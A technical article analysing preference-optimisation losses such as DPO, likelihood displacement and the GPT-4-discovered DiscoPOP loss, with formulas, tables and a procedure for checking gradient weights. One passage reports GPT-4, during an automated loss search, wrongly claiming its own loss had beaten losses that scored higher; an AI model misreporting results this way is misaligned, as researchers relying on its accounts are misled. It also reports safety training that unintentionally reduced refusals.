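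Here a·b is 6, ‖a‖² is 4 and ‖b‖² is 13. The step raises ρ by 0.5, as intended, but both responses in the dataset lose probability to the unseen one. At a margin of zero, the squared loss has four times the logistic weight, so its step would be four times as long, in the same direction.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* reports the same pattern in a long DPO run that trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 preference pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected responses fell from −259 to −437. The gap between them therefore widened by 117 nats even though the chosen responses became less likely.

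### Likelihood displacement

The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees. The answer is a single token. They first trained each model for one epoch to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

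| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Opposite or conflicting tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The experiment used one prompt and one-token answers, so neither conflicts between pairs nor long responses can be the cause. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the model's internal vectors. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of that token's output vector with a hidden vector that represents the context. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never". The two tokens have similar meanings, so the subtraction can remove much of what they share, and the remaining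 direction may favour "Yes". The theory covers any loss that is a convex, differentiable function of the log-probability gap, and experiments with IPO and DPO gave similar results.

For longer responses, they propose a similarity score that needs no backward pass. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²,

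which has the same form as the condition a·b > ‖a‖², with hidden vectors in place of gradients. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking by this score. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses' log-probabilities fell, and on the lowest-scoring pairs they rose. Edit distance, an earlier candidate for explaining displacement, did not predict it.

In the most serious result, safety training meant only to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them comply more often. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. The starting models already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs compared two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5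 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts.

Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the fall in refusal rates without changing the loss. This filter removed pairs whose two responses were too similar. Adding a supervised term for the chosen response also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates further.

### Why similar responses share a gradient

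Yuan and colleagues studied the overlap at the token level. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using chosen and rejected responses that differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The chosen log-probability rose when the response was that single word, but fell when identical words followed it, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". It fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients of the differing words pointed in opposing directions, while those of the shared words were nearly parallel. Lowering the log-probability of the shared words in the rejected response therefore lowered it in the chosen response too.

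The inequality did not fully hold in this test. With both the short and the long ending, the chosen response lost probability even though a·b stayed below the level at which that should happen. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The overlap explains the trend but does not give a reliable threshold.

Their theory for single-token responses also seems to contradict the experiment with "No" and "Never", since it predicts that the chosen token always gains. The difference lies in which parameters can move. Yuan and colleagues freeze the hidden vector h and train only the output layer. The chosen token's log-probability then changes in proportion to

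(1 − π_θ(y_w) + π_θ(y_l)) ‖h‖²,

which cannot be negative. Razin and colleagues let the hidden vector move as well, and that movement can lower the chosen token's probability.

### Why a bounded margin is not a cure

A finite target margin limits displacement on a pair, but much of the chosen response's probability may be lost before training reaches that margin. In the three-response example, a − b stays the same throughout training, so the policy depends only on ρ, not on the loss that produced it. At β = 0.1, the hinge loss and the squared loss (x − 1)² stop at ρ = 10. By then the chosen response has a probability of about one in a million, and the unseen response has almost all the rest. At β = 1, they stop at ρ = 1, where the chosen response has a probability of 0.11 and the unseen response 0.84.

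A weight that vanishes at large positive margins may concentrate training on the pairs that cause the problem. When a and b are similar, ‖a − b‖² is small, so the margin grows slowly and the weight stays high. Pairs with clearly different responses saturate first, which leaves similar pairs with a larger share of the total weight. The weight can therefore change the direction of a batch's update, although it cannot change the direction of any single pair's update.

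*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a more basic limit. In its example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 1/2 each and a third response none. IPO's loss fixes the ratio of the first two probabilities but not their total. If the first response wins every comparison and β = 1, the original form of IPO sets the ratio at e^0.5, or about 1.65. The probabilities 0.62, 0.38 and 0 achieve this, and so do 0.062, 0.038 and 0.90. Both policies minimise the loss, but the second has an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. The published proof gives the wrong ratio for general preferences, since its ratio is not one when annotators are evenly split, but the argument holds for any fixed ratio.

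Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues made a similar point with a toy problem that has two contradictory labels. Song and colleagues prove that even unlimited, consistent data would not help if the data never include the third response. A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the divergence would be large rather than infinite.

Moving probability to unseen responses is not always harmful. Song and colleagues also describe three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and data that compare only the first two. If the reward increases towards the third, a model that learns this trend should raise the probability of the third response and lower that of the other two. The reward printed in the paper increases in the opposite direction, so the example works only if its two coefficients are swapped. In a simulation with 100 responses and shared features,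 DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the chosen responses lost probability. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but it had no information about which of them were good.

### Changing the direction

One group of remedies gives the two gradients different coefficients. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length. The chosen response's first-order change is then proportional to ‖a‖(1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle between the gradients, so it cannot be negative. In the three-response example, the chosen response then gains a little probability instead of losing it. Adding a supervised term also increases the coefficient on a. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, chosen log-probabilities rose under losses with such a term, including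 the full SLiC objective, and fell under DPO.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* shrinks the coefficient on b. *ACPO* (2026) applies an asymmetric constraint to vision-language models. This constraint kept the chosen response's implicit reward fairly steady while the rejected response's fell. *GAW-PO* (2026) scores each token of the rejected response by how closely its gradient aligns with the preferred direction.

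*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) and *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also recommend separate coefficients, but part of their argument is weak. Both papers differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l). This imbalance does not carry over directly to the parameter gradient, because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Multiplying by the probabilities cancels the factor and leaves the coefficients on a and b equal.

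Another approach replaces the KL divergence used to derive the DPO loss. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) consider penalties that average f(u) over the reference model's responses, where u is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. The KL divergence corresponds to f(u) = u log u, which is lowest at u = 1/e. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the dataset's responses, then at every optimum of that objective, the dataset's responses have at most 1/e of their probability under the reference model. They call f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at u = 1 or above, and prove that this condition is necessary to prevent such a drop, but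 do not prove that it is sufficient.

Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses f(u) = (log u)²/2. With L = log u for each response, its margin is

x = β (L_w e^(−L_w) − L_l e^(−L_l)),

and differentiating −log σ(x) gives each response's gradient a coefficient of βσ(−x)(1 − L)e^(−L), with a minus sign for the rejected response. Both L values are zero at the start, so the first step is identical to DPO's. If other pairs later push the chosen response down further than the rejected one, its coefficient becomes the larger of the two and pulls it back. But if the rejected response has fallen further, its own coefficient is larger. After the first step in the three-response example, the coefficients are in a ratio of 1.8 to 4.0, and the next step would lower the chosen response again.

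Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs and compared it with the starting model, using GPT-4 as judge. χPO, an earlier method, uses an f-divergence whose generator f(u) has its minimum at u = 0.57.

| Win rate after | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 epochs | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 epochs | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

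Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6 per cent kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. In a second test with a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6 per cent under DPO and 1.6 per cent under SquaredPO.

The experiment shows that SquaredPO prevents the decline, but not that the change of direction is responsible. All three losses used β = 0.01, and at that setting SquaredPO saturates much earlier. If the chosen response has not moved and the rejected one has lost 6 nats, the margin is 0.06 under DPO and 24 under SquaredPO, so SquaredPO has practically stopped training on the pair. A win rate of 51 per cent also means the model was hardly better than before training. DPO with a larger β, or stopped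 after one epoch, might have done just as well.

Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated on text sampled from the current policy, so the penalty also applies to unseen responses that the policy becomes likely to produce. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, adding the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. The sampling lengthened one epoch of chat training from 3 hours to 18.

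No remedy for displacement has become standard. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports better results from a training curriculum than from two losses with extra terms for the chosen response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats displacement as a critical problem and proposes learning from random perturbations of the model instead of margin gradients.

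### Failures that the tails can and cannot predict

The tails can predict failures that depend on the size of the margin, such as endless growth on a fitted pair or slow recovery of a badly misordered one. They also help predict how severe displacement becomes, since displacement can go further under a loss that lets ρ grow further.

Whether displacement happens depends on how the gradients overlap, and whether it does harm depends on which responses gain probability. Neither can be inferred from the margins. Two runs can have the same margin, weight and loss on every pair while the chosen responses become more probable in one run and less probable in the other. The chosen responses' log-probabilities distinguish the two runs, but only sampled text can show where the lost probability went. In the refusal experiment, it went to answers that complied with unsafe requests.

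## The weight of the DiscoPOP loss

Nearly all the losses in the earlier experiments have a positive weight at a margin of zero, where training starts. The DiscoPOP loss has a negative weight there, so its first step moves the policy towards the rejected responses. GPT-4 wrote this loss in 2024, and models trained with it scored about as well as models trained with DPO.

### The search

Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as a researcher testing loss functions. They asked for its reasoning, a name and Python code, and fixed β at 0.05. The prompt also listed four known losses with their MT-Bench scores: 7.888 for the logistic loss, 7.881 for the hinge loss, 7.840 for the squared loss and 7.603 for a pairwise version of KTO, a loss based on Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions and uses GPT-4 to grade the answers out of 10.

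Each new loss first went through a unit test. If it failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. A loss that passed replaced DPO in the last stage of training a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had already learned to follow instructions. Training made two passes through a public dataset of about 7,000 pairs, or about 100 updates at the batch size of 128 listed in the model card for Sakana AI's *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*. Each run took half an hour on eight GPUs. GPT-4 then received the model's MT-Bench score and proposed the next loss. The search evaluated about 100 losses this way.

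GPT-4's explanations of why a loss worked are unreliable. In the one run that Lu and colleagues print in full, its first proposal scored 7.709, and GPT-4 then wrote that this loss had outperformed the hinge and squared losses, although both had scored higher. The scores did help GPT-4. In a smaller trial on image classification, it proposed worse losses without them and did not refine its earlier ideas.

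The researchers then tested the best losses on tasks outside the search. They chose the log-ratio modulated loss (LRML) as their "discovered preference optimisation" (DiscoPOP) because of its results on those tasks and its unusual shape. It had ranked sixth on MT-Bench among the seven discovered losses in their catalogue.

### The formula and its derivative

The DiscoPOP loss is a blend of the logistic and exponential losses in which the proportions depend on the margin. Let s = σ(x/τ), with the temperature τ = 0.05. The loss is

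f(x) = (1 − s) log(1 + e^(−x)) + s e^(−x).

The loss is nearly logistic at clearly negative margins, where s is close to 0, and nearly exponential at clearly positive margins, where s is close to 1. The paper also prints two versions of this formula with sign errors, one in the first factor and one in the exponential, but the version above matches GPT-4's code.

Three things change as x grows: the logistic loss, the exponential loss and the proportions of the blend. The proportion s increases at a rate of s(1 − s)/τ, so the product rule gives

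w(x) = (1 − s) σ(−x) + s e^(−x) − [s(1 − s)/τ] · [e^(−x) − log(1 + e^(−x))].

The first two terms are an average of the logistic and exponential weights, so they are always positive. The third comes from the changing blend and is always negative, because e^(−x) is larger than log(1 + e^(−x)) at every margin. As the margin grows, the blend shifts from the lower loss to the higher one, which raises the total. The small τ makes this shift abrupt, with most of it between x = −0.15 and x = 0.15, where the factor 1/τ multiplies its effect by 20.

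### Both tails match DPO's

As x goes to minus infinity, s is close to e^(x/τ). The exponential part of the weight, s e^(−x), is then close to e^(x/τ − x), which is e^(19x) at τ = 0.05 and vanishes almost at once. The blend term vanishes at the same rate, leaving σ(−x), the DPO weight, which tends to 1. At x = −0.5 the two weights already differ by less than 0.1 per cent.

As x goes to plus infinity, 1 − s is close to e^(−x/τ), so the logistic part and the blend term disappear and the weight tends to e^(−x). The DPO weight has the same limiting form. The DiscoPOP weight is about 1 + e^(−x) times the DPO weight, a factor of 1.61 at x = 0.5, 1.14 at x = 2 and practically 1 at x = 10.

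Lu and colleagues write that at large positive ρ the exponential term dominates and emphasises larger differences more strongly, and that at large negative ρ the logistic loss copes well with moderate differences. The exponential term does dominate on the positive side, but its weight shrinks towards zero there, as the logistic weight does. On the negative side, the loss is the DPO loss. The tail arguments for DPO therefore apply to DiscoPOP too. A fitted pair's margin should keep growing logarithmically, and a pair with a wrong label should keep a weight near 1 however strongly the rest of the data contradict it.

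The match on the negative side depends on τ. If τ is above 1, both e^(x/τ − x) and the weight grow without limit as x falls. At τ = 1, the exponential part only adds a constant to the loss, so the weight still tends to 1. The positive tail is the same for every τ.

GPT-4's version of the code, which Sakana AI reproduces in the model card, has no τ and computes the blend as σ(ρ), without β. This is identical to σ(x/0.05) at β = 0.05, but at any other β it amounts to setting τ = β. Lu and colleagues introduced the fixed τ because the shape of the loss would otherwise change with β. Anyone who copies the original code and uses β = 2.5 will give a pair at a margin of −10 a weight of about 240, where DPO gives it 1.

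### The pocket around zero

At x = 0, s is 1/2. The logistic part of the weight is 0.25 and the exponential part is 0.5. The blend term is (0.25/0.05) × (1 − log 2), or about 1.53. The weight is therefore

w(0) = 0.25 + 0.5 − 1.53 ≈ −0.78,

compared with +0.5 for DPO. The loss thus fails the requirement that f′(0) be negative, which every loss in Tang and colleagues' family meets. In plain gradient descent, the first full-batch step is the DPO step turned round and made 57 per cent longer, so it lowers the average margin. If annotators disagree about a pair, the same reversal pushes its margin towards the minority's choice at first.

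The loss has a local minimum at x ≈ −0.119 and a local maximum at x ≈ 0.072. Between them the weight is negative, and it reaches its lowest value, about −0.82, near x = −0.015. A pair that starts at x = 0 and moves in small steps under only its own gradient settles at the local minimum.

| x | ρ at β = 0.05 | DPO weight | DiscoPOP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | −10 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
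| −0.119 | −2.4 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.78 |
| 0.072 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

These weights are calculated from the published formula. The paper describes the loss as having a non-convex segment and "negative gradients at the starting point". The loss does have a non-convex segment, but by the formula its slope at zero is positive and its weight there is negative.

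Lu and colleagues place the minimum at −2.3714 and the maximum at 1.44012 and label both as values of βρ, but the losses printed beside them show that they are values of x/τ. The printed loss at the minimum is 0.7859, which matches x = −0.119, whereas the loss at x = −2.37 would be 2.46. Multiplying both positions by τ gives x, and dividing x by β gives ρ.

| β | ρ at the minimum | ρ at the maximum | Width of the pocket in ρ |
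|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | 19 |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | −0.047 | 0.029 | 0.076 |

The pocket covers the same range of margins at every β, but ρ has to change 250 times as much to cross it at β = 0.01 as at β = 2.5. The paper remarks that the loss takes the form of the DPO loss at high β. It looks that way on a plot covering a wide range of ρ because the pocket is too narrow to see.

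The pocket exists only because τ is small. In general,

w(0) = 3/4 − (1 − log 2)/(4τ),

which is positive once τ exceeds about 0.102, and the whole pocket disappears at τ ≈ 0.11. GPT-4's unmodified code at β = 0.1, a common setting, therefore starts with a weight of −0.017, close to no gradient at all. At β = 0.01 the same code starts with a weight of about −6.9. The search never varied β, so it could not have shown how much the shape of this loss depends on it.

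### Scores close to DPO's

DiscoPOP scored 7.916 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 7.888. The benchmark averages 160 grades, so the gap is fewer than 5 points out of a possible 1,600. The printed search log gives an idea of how much such scores vary by chance. GPT-4's first proposed loss subtracts 0.1 from ρ before multiplying by β, which shifts the margin by 0.005 and raises the initial weight from 0.5 to 0.501. This loss is practically the same as DPO, but it scored 0.18 lower, more than six times the gap between DiscoPOP and DPO.

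Lu and colleagues included two DPO models in their evaluation on AlpacaEval 2, which the search did not use: their own run and the official Hugging Face model trained with the same recipe. The errors are standard errors.

| Win rate, per cent | DPO, own run | DPO, official model | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against GPT-4 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 13.21 ± 1.02 |
| Against GPT-4, length-controlled | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 14.78 ± 0.67 |
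| Against the starting model, length-controlled | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 59.88 ± 0.41 | 65.18 ± 0.32 |

The headline gain over DPO, from 11.23 to 13.21 per cent, is about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. The length-controlled gain over the researchers' own DPO run is about 2.1 standard errors, but the official DPO model matches DiscoPOP on that measure. In the last row, DiscoPOP leads by more than four standard errors, but the two DPO models differ from each other by 3.5 points, nearly twice DiscoPOP's lead over the better one. The printed errors evidently leave out most of the variation between training runs, so this lead is not decisive.

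On summaries of Reddit posts, DiscoPOP won 87.6 per cent of comparisons with human-preferred summaries and DPO won 88.3, each with an error of about 1.1. DiscoPOP's clearest advantage was in continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where a GPT-2 model trained with it earned a higher reward at a lower KL divergence than one trained with DPO when β was between 0.025 and 0.1. A loss with a reversed initial weight can therefore train a model about as well as DPO, but it does not follow from these results that the reversal helps.

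Of the four losses whose curves Lu and colleagues plot, DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy on held-out pairs. The formula makes this likely, because a pair resting at the loss's minimum has a negative margin and counts as an error. The low accuracy did not reduce the model's chat scores.

### Does the pocket catch noisy labels?

Lu and colleagues suggest that the pocket may be useful because it catches pairs with noisy or wrong labels. To test this, they grouped the training pairs from the film-review task by their position relative to the loss's two turning points. They also measured the gap between the two responses in each pair, using scores from a sentiment classifier. The paper prints the average gaps for the two outer regions the wrong way round. Weighted by each region's share of pairs, the printed averages give an overall gap of 1.32, but the paper reports 3.86, which is exactly what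 they give when swapped.

| Region | Share of pairs | Average score gap, as printed | Average score gap, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum | 6.22% | 4.09 | 1.14 |
| Between minimum and maximum | 1.35% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Above the maximum | 92.43% | 1.14 | 4.09 |

The printed version supports the researchers' explanation, because the pairs below the minimum seem clear-cut and only those in the pocket seem ambiguous. The corrected version supports it much less. In the corrected version, pairs below the minimum have score gaps almost as small as those in the pocket, and there are more than four times as many of them. The score gaps differ mainly between pairs that reached a clearly positive margin and pairs that did not. DPO would probably produce the same difference, since close pairs give a model less to learn from, but the paper includes no such comparison.

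The minimum attracts pairs from both sides, so a pair trapped there would drift slightly above and below it as other pairs change the model, and some trapped pairs would fall in the 6.22 per cent. The share of trapped pairs is therefore not simply 1.35 per cent, and could be anything up to about 7.6 per cent.

A small score gap is also different from a wrong label. If a pair has a large true difference but the wrong label, the rest of the data would push its margin far below the minimum, where DiscoPOP gives it the full DPO weight. Redescending losses such as Hölder-DPO stop correcting such pairs. DiscoPOP can stop correcting a pair only if the rest of the data leave its margin close to zero.

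### Failures at low and high β

The film-review runs with β between 0.025 and 1 converged, all with rewards above 0.86. At β = 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and its reward was about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that training was caught in the local minimum at negative ρ.

The formula supports this explanation. The first step moves the policy towards the rejected reviews, which here are the negative ones. At β = 0.01, the average pair would settle at ρ = −11.9, where the policy's probability ratio of rejected to chosen review is about 150,000 times the reference model's. To escape, ρ must rise by 19 nats against the gradient, compared with 7.6 nats at β = 0.025. These runs used AdamW, so step length depends little on β and the wider interval takes more steps to cross. Two further observations would settle the matter: the training loss of a trapped run should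 level off near 0.79, its value at the minimum, and a higher learning rate should free the run.

At β = 2.5 and β = 5, training failed differently. The loss spiked, then read zero, and the model's outputs became NaN ("not a number"), the value software returns for undefined results. Lu and colleagues think a large gradient in the non-convex part of the loss may have caused this, and they suggest gradient clipping.

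That explanation is hard to reconcile with the weight. Inside the pocket, the weight's magnitude never exceeds 0.82, while the DPO weight approaches 1 on pairs with very negative margins, so at the same β the pocket cannot produce a larger coefficient on ∇ρ than DPO can. At high β, however, the weight changes sign unusually quickly. At β = 2.5 it goes from −0.82 to +0.75 as ρ rises by about a tenth of a nat, so a single update can carry a pair across the whole pocket. This makes the first steps erratic, but clipping would not change their signs.

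The NaN outputs more likely come from floating-point arithmetic. The code computes e^(−x) and then multiplies it by s. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^(−x) overflows to infinity once x falls below about −88.7. By then the computer has already rounded s to zero, and zero times infinity is NaN. The exact product is close to zero, so the NaN results only from rounding and overflow. This happens when ρ falls below about −1,774 at β = 0.05, −35 at β = 2.5 and −18 at β = 5. One such pair makes the batch's average loss NaN, and the next update spreads NaN to the model's parameters. Clipping would not prevent this, because the norm of the gradient would also be NaN.

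The overflow is consistent with the order of events, because as a pair's margin falls toward −88.7, its loss rises toward 88.7, which would appear as a spike. It does not explain the reading of zero, unless the logging software dropped NaN values. The paper does not report the margins in these runs, so the explanation is untested. Computing the product as exp(log σ(x/τ) − x) removes the risk, because the exponent is close to 19x at negative margins and cannot overflow there. If runs at β = 2.5 still failed after that change, the sign changes in the pocket would become the most likely cause.

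### How training leaves the pocket

Every pair's margin starts inside the pocket, yet 92 per cent of the film-review pairs ended above it, and nobody has explained how. Small steps on one pair cannot raise its margin above the pocket. Small steps on many similar pairs cannot either, because at the start a step on any one pair also lowers the margins of the others.

At β = 0.05, the pocket is close enough for training to reach. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-gemma-dpo*, a DPO model trained from the same starting model on the same data, has an average margin of 1.76 on held-out pairs. If its β was also 0.05, that margin corresponds to a ρ of 35, or about 0.35 nats per update over 100 updates. The edge of the pocket is only 1.4 nats from the start, and the barrier is low, since the loss rises only from 0.847 at zero to 0.878 at the maximum.

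The difficulty is that the reversed weight lowers most margins, but there are at least two possible routes past the maximum. First, pairs affect one another, so the first reversed steps raise the margins of pairs whose gradients oppose the average, and some of these may pass the maximum and gain a positive weight. The second route is through momentum, since AdamW averages the gradient over roughly the last ten steps. If the early steps carry most pairs well below the minimum, their positive weights there push the policy back up, and the accumulated momentum may carry it through the pocket before the reversed weight can stop it. Both routes are slowed by the schedule, because Sakana AI lists a warm-up over the first tenth of training, which makes steps shortest while the pairs are still close to zero. Recording ρ for a few hundred pairs over the first 20 updates would distinguish the two routes.

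Lu and colleagues speculate that the reversed start might act as a curriculum, which orders what the model learns first, or as a source of useful randomness. Training with τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.15 at the same β would test this directly, because the second setting keeps the blend and both tails but has no pocket.

Later work has mostly ruled out such a shape instead of studying it. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), who share one author with the DiscoPOP paper, ran another automated search in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, using evolution on simulated robots. They built their candidate losses only from increasing functions, so none could have a reversed weight. The losses they found still beat the standard ones on their robot tasks, mainly by continuing to train on pairs well after the chosen behaviour had become the more likely one. *Preference Optimization by Estimating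 the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) derives a family of losses from a strictly convex function and proves that the gradient weight is positive at every margin, so the choice of function can change how strongly each pair counts but cannot reverse the weight.

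## Other discovered losses and how to check a weight before training

Computing the gradient weight takes a fraction of a second and reveals the reversal in DiscoPOP, but the search that produced the loss did not include this check. Lu and colleagues used unit tests that caught code errors and outputs of the wrong shape. In the one search run they print, 14 losses passed these tests and went on to training. At the start of training, four of the 14 had a weight that was zero or reversed on some or all pairs, and three of those four received the lowest scores in the run.

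### A procedure for unfamiliar code

Most preference losses are functions of four log-probabilities and β. One can plot the weight by fixing the two reference values, varying the policy's values so that x runs from −100 to 100, and differentiating the output with respect to x. Symbolic differentiation gives exact limits, while automatic differentiation gives the slope that training will use, which can differ from the true slope if the code contains a yes/no condition. Near zero, x should change in steps of about 0.01 because the reversed part of the DiscoPOP weight is only 0.19 wide.

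| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Change the log-probabilities while holding ρ fixed | Dependence on something other than ρ | Whether the designer intended it |
| Double β and halve ρ | Whether β enters only through βρ | Which β trains best |
| Sign of w(0) | Direction of the first step | Whether training recovers from a bad start |
| Sign changes on the grid | Margins where a pair can get stuck | Whether momentum or other pairs will free it |
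| Ratio of w(−100) to w(−50), and of w(100) to w(50) | The class of each tail | How many pairs will reach it |
| Automatic slope against the difference between neighbouring values | Jumps in the loss | Whether a jump does any harm |
| Repeat in the precision used for training | Overflow and undefined values | Whether margins get that far |
| Put the same pair in different batches | Dependence on batch statistics | The average effect over a whole run |

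In the fifth check, a ratio near 1 indicates a constant tail, and a ratio near 2 indicates one that grows linearly. Exponential tails give ratios that are very large or close to zero. The grid can still give a misleading result when the weight approaches its limit slowly. For example, FocalPO's weight is still about −0.03 at a margin of −100, although its limit is zero.

A loss that fails the first check has no single curve w(x), so its weight has to be plotted against a second variable as well. SimPO fails this check by design because it has no reference model.

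### Four losses that fail at the start

| Loss in the printed run | Weight at the start | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected label smoothing | −0.05 | 6.43 |
| Certainty-scaled logistic | 0 | 7.33 |
| Adaptive-margin logistic | 0 on correctly ranked pairs, 1 on misranked pairs | 7.52 |
| Annealed logistic and hinge | −0.78 | 7.67 |

The other ten losses averaged 7.76.

The label-smoothing loss was meant to treat each label as 90 per cent certain. GPT-4's code added a second term that treats every label as wrong, and the two terms together have the weight

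w(x) = 0.45 − σ(x).

This is the weight of cDPO with an assumed error rate of 55 per cent. It is negative at every margin above −0.2, so the loss trains the policy to prefer the rejected responses. GPT-4 concluded from the score that label smoothing might not suit preference training.

The certainty-scaled loss multiplies a logistic loss by the average absolute change in the two log-probabilities since training began. That average is zero at the start, so the loss is also zero. Because the loss can never be negative, the starting model is already a global minimum, and 7.33 is probably close to that model's score.

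In the adaptive-margin loss, let u be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and let v be the same gap under the reference model. The code applies the logistic loss to β(u − v − |u| + |v|). When u is positive, u − |u| is zero, so the loss doesn't depend on the policy and the pair's gradient is zero, which means the loss trains only on pairs that the policy misranks.

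The annealed loss shifts from logistic to hinge as ρ grows. At a margin of zero, the hinge and exponential losses have the same value and slope, so the weight there matches DiscoPOP's. The reversed region, from about −0.12 to 0.07, is also nearly the same.

A negative weight at zero margin is a warning sign, but a loss that has one can still work. DiscoPOP scored 7.916 despite this, probably because its weight is positive again a short distance away. The label-smoothing loss has no positive weight further up. Some of the available theory also does not cover losses with a negative weight at zero. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) assumes that f′(0) is negative or that the loss is the hinge, so its analysis does not apply to DiscoPOP.

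### PADLL and CELL

Lu and colleagues' catalogue contains six discovered losses besides DiscoPOP. The performance adaptive decay logistic loss (PADLL) multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9, and by a further 0.5 if ρ is negative. Its weight is 0.9σ(−x) when x is zero or above, and 0.45σ(−x) when x is negative. Both tails belong to the same classes as DPO's, but PADLL gives a pair at a margin of −10 the same weight as a pair at zero, whereas DPO gives the pair at −10 twice the weight of the pair at zero.

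The loss doubles from 0.31 to 0.62 as a pair's margin rises through zero. Automatic differentiation treats the condition "ρ is negative" as a constant, so the gradient does not reflect this jump and training pushes pairs across it. This makes the logged loss misleading, because it falls when a pair's margin drops just below zero.

Halving the weight of contradicted labels also exaggerates preferences. If a share p of annotators prefers response A and A's margin is positive, the opposing gradients cancel at a margin of log(2p/(1 − p)). With 80 per cent agreement, the margin settles at 2.08, compared with 1.39 under DPO. When p is between one third and two thirds, the margin can settle on either side of zero, so if training on other pairs moves it to the minority's side, it can stay there.

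GPT-4 proposed PADLL on the theory that choices "heavily mismatched with the reference" might be outliers or errors. The code halves the weight of every negative-margin pair, whether the mismatch is slight or heavy. A redescending loss would follow that idea more closely.

The combined exponential and logistic loss (CELL) is an equal mixture of the two, with weight

w(x) = ½σ(−x) + ½e^(−x).

The loss is convex and grows exponentially as the margin becomes more negative. At a margin of −10 the weight is about 11,000, or 15,000 times its starting value. The loss's exponential term overflows at the same margin as DiscoPOP's, and the grid check would catch this overflow.

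### Losses that depend on the rest of the batch

The dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss (DBAQL) also mixes a logistic and an exponential loss, in proportions that depend on the batch. The logistic share is c = σ(V), where V is the variance of ρ across the batch. Lu and colleagues trained with two pairs on each GPU at a time, so V is half the squared difference between the two pairs' values of ρ. At the start of training, V is zero and c is ½. Once the two values differ by 4 nats, c exceeds 0.999 and the loss is almost purely logistic.

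The negative tail therefore depends on how the margin of a pair's partner changes. If one pair's margin falls while its partner's does not change, the exponential share shrinks faster than the exponential grows, and the tail is constant. If both margins fall, V stays small and the tail grows.

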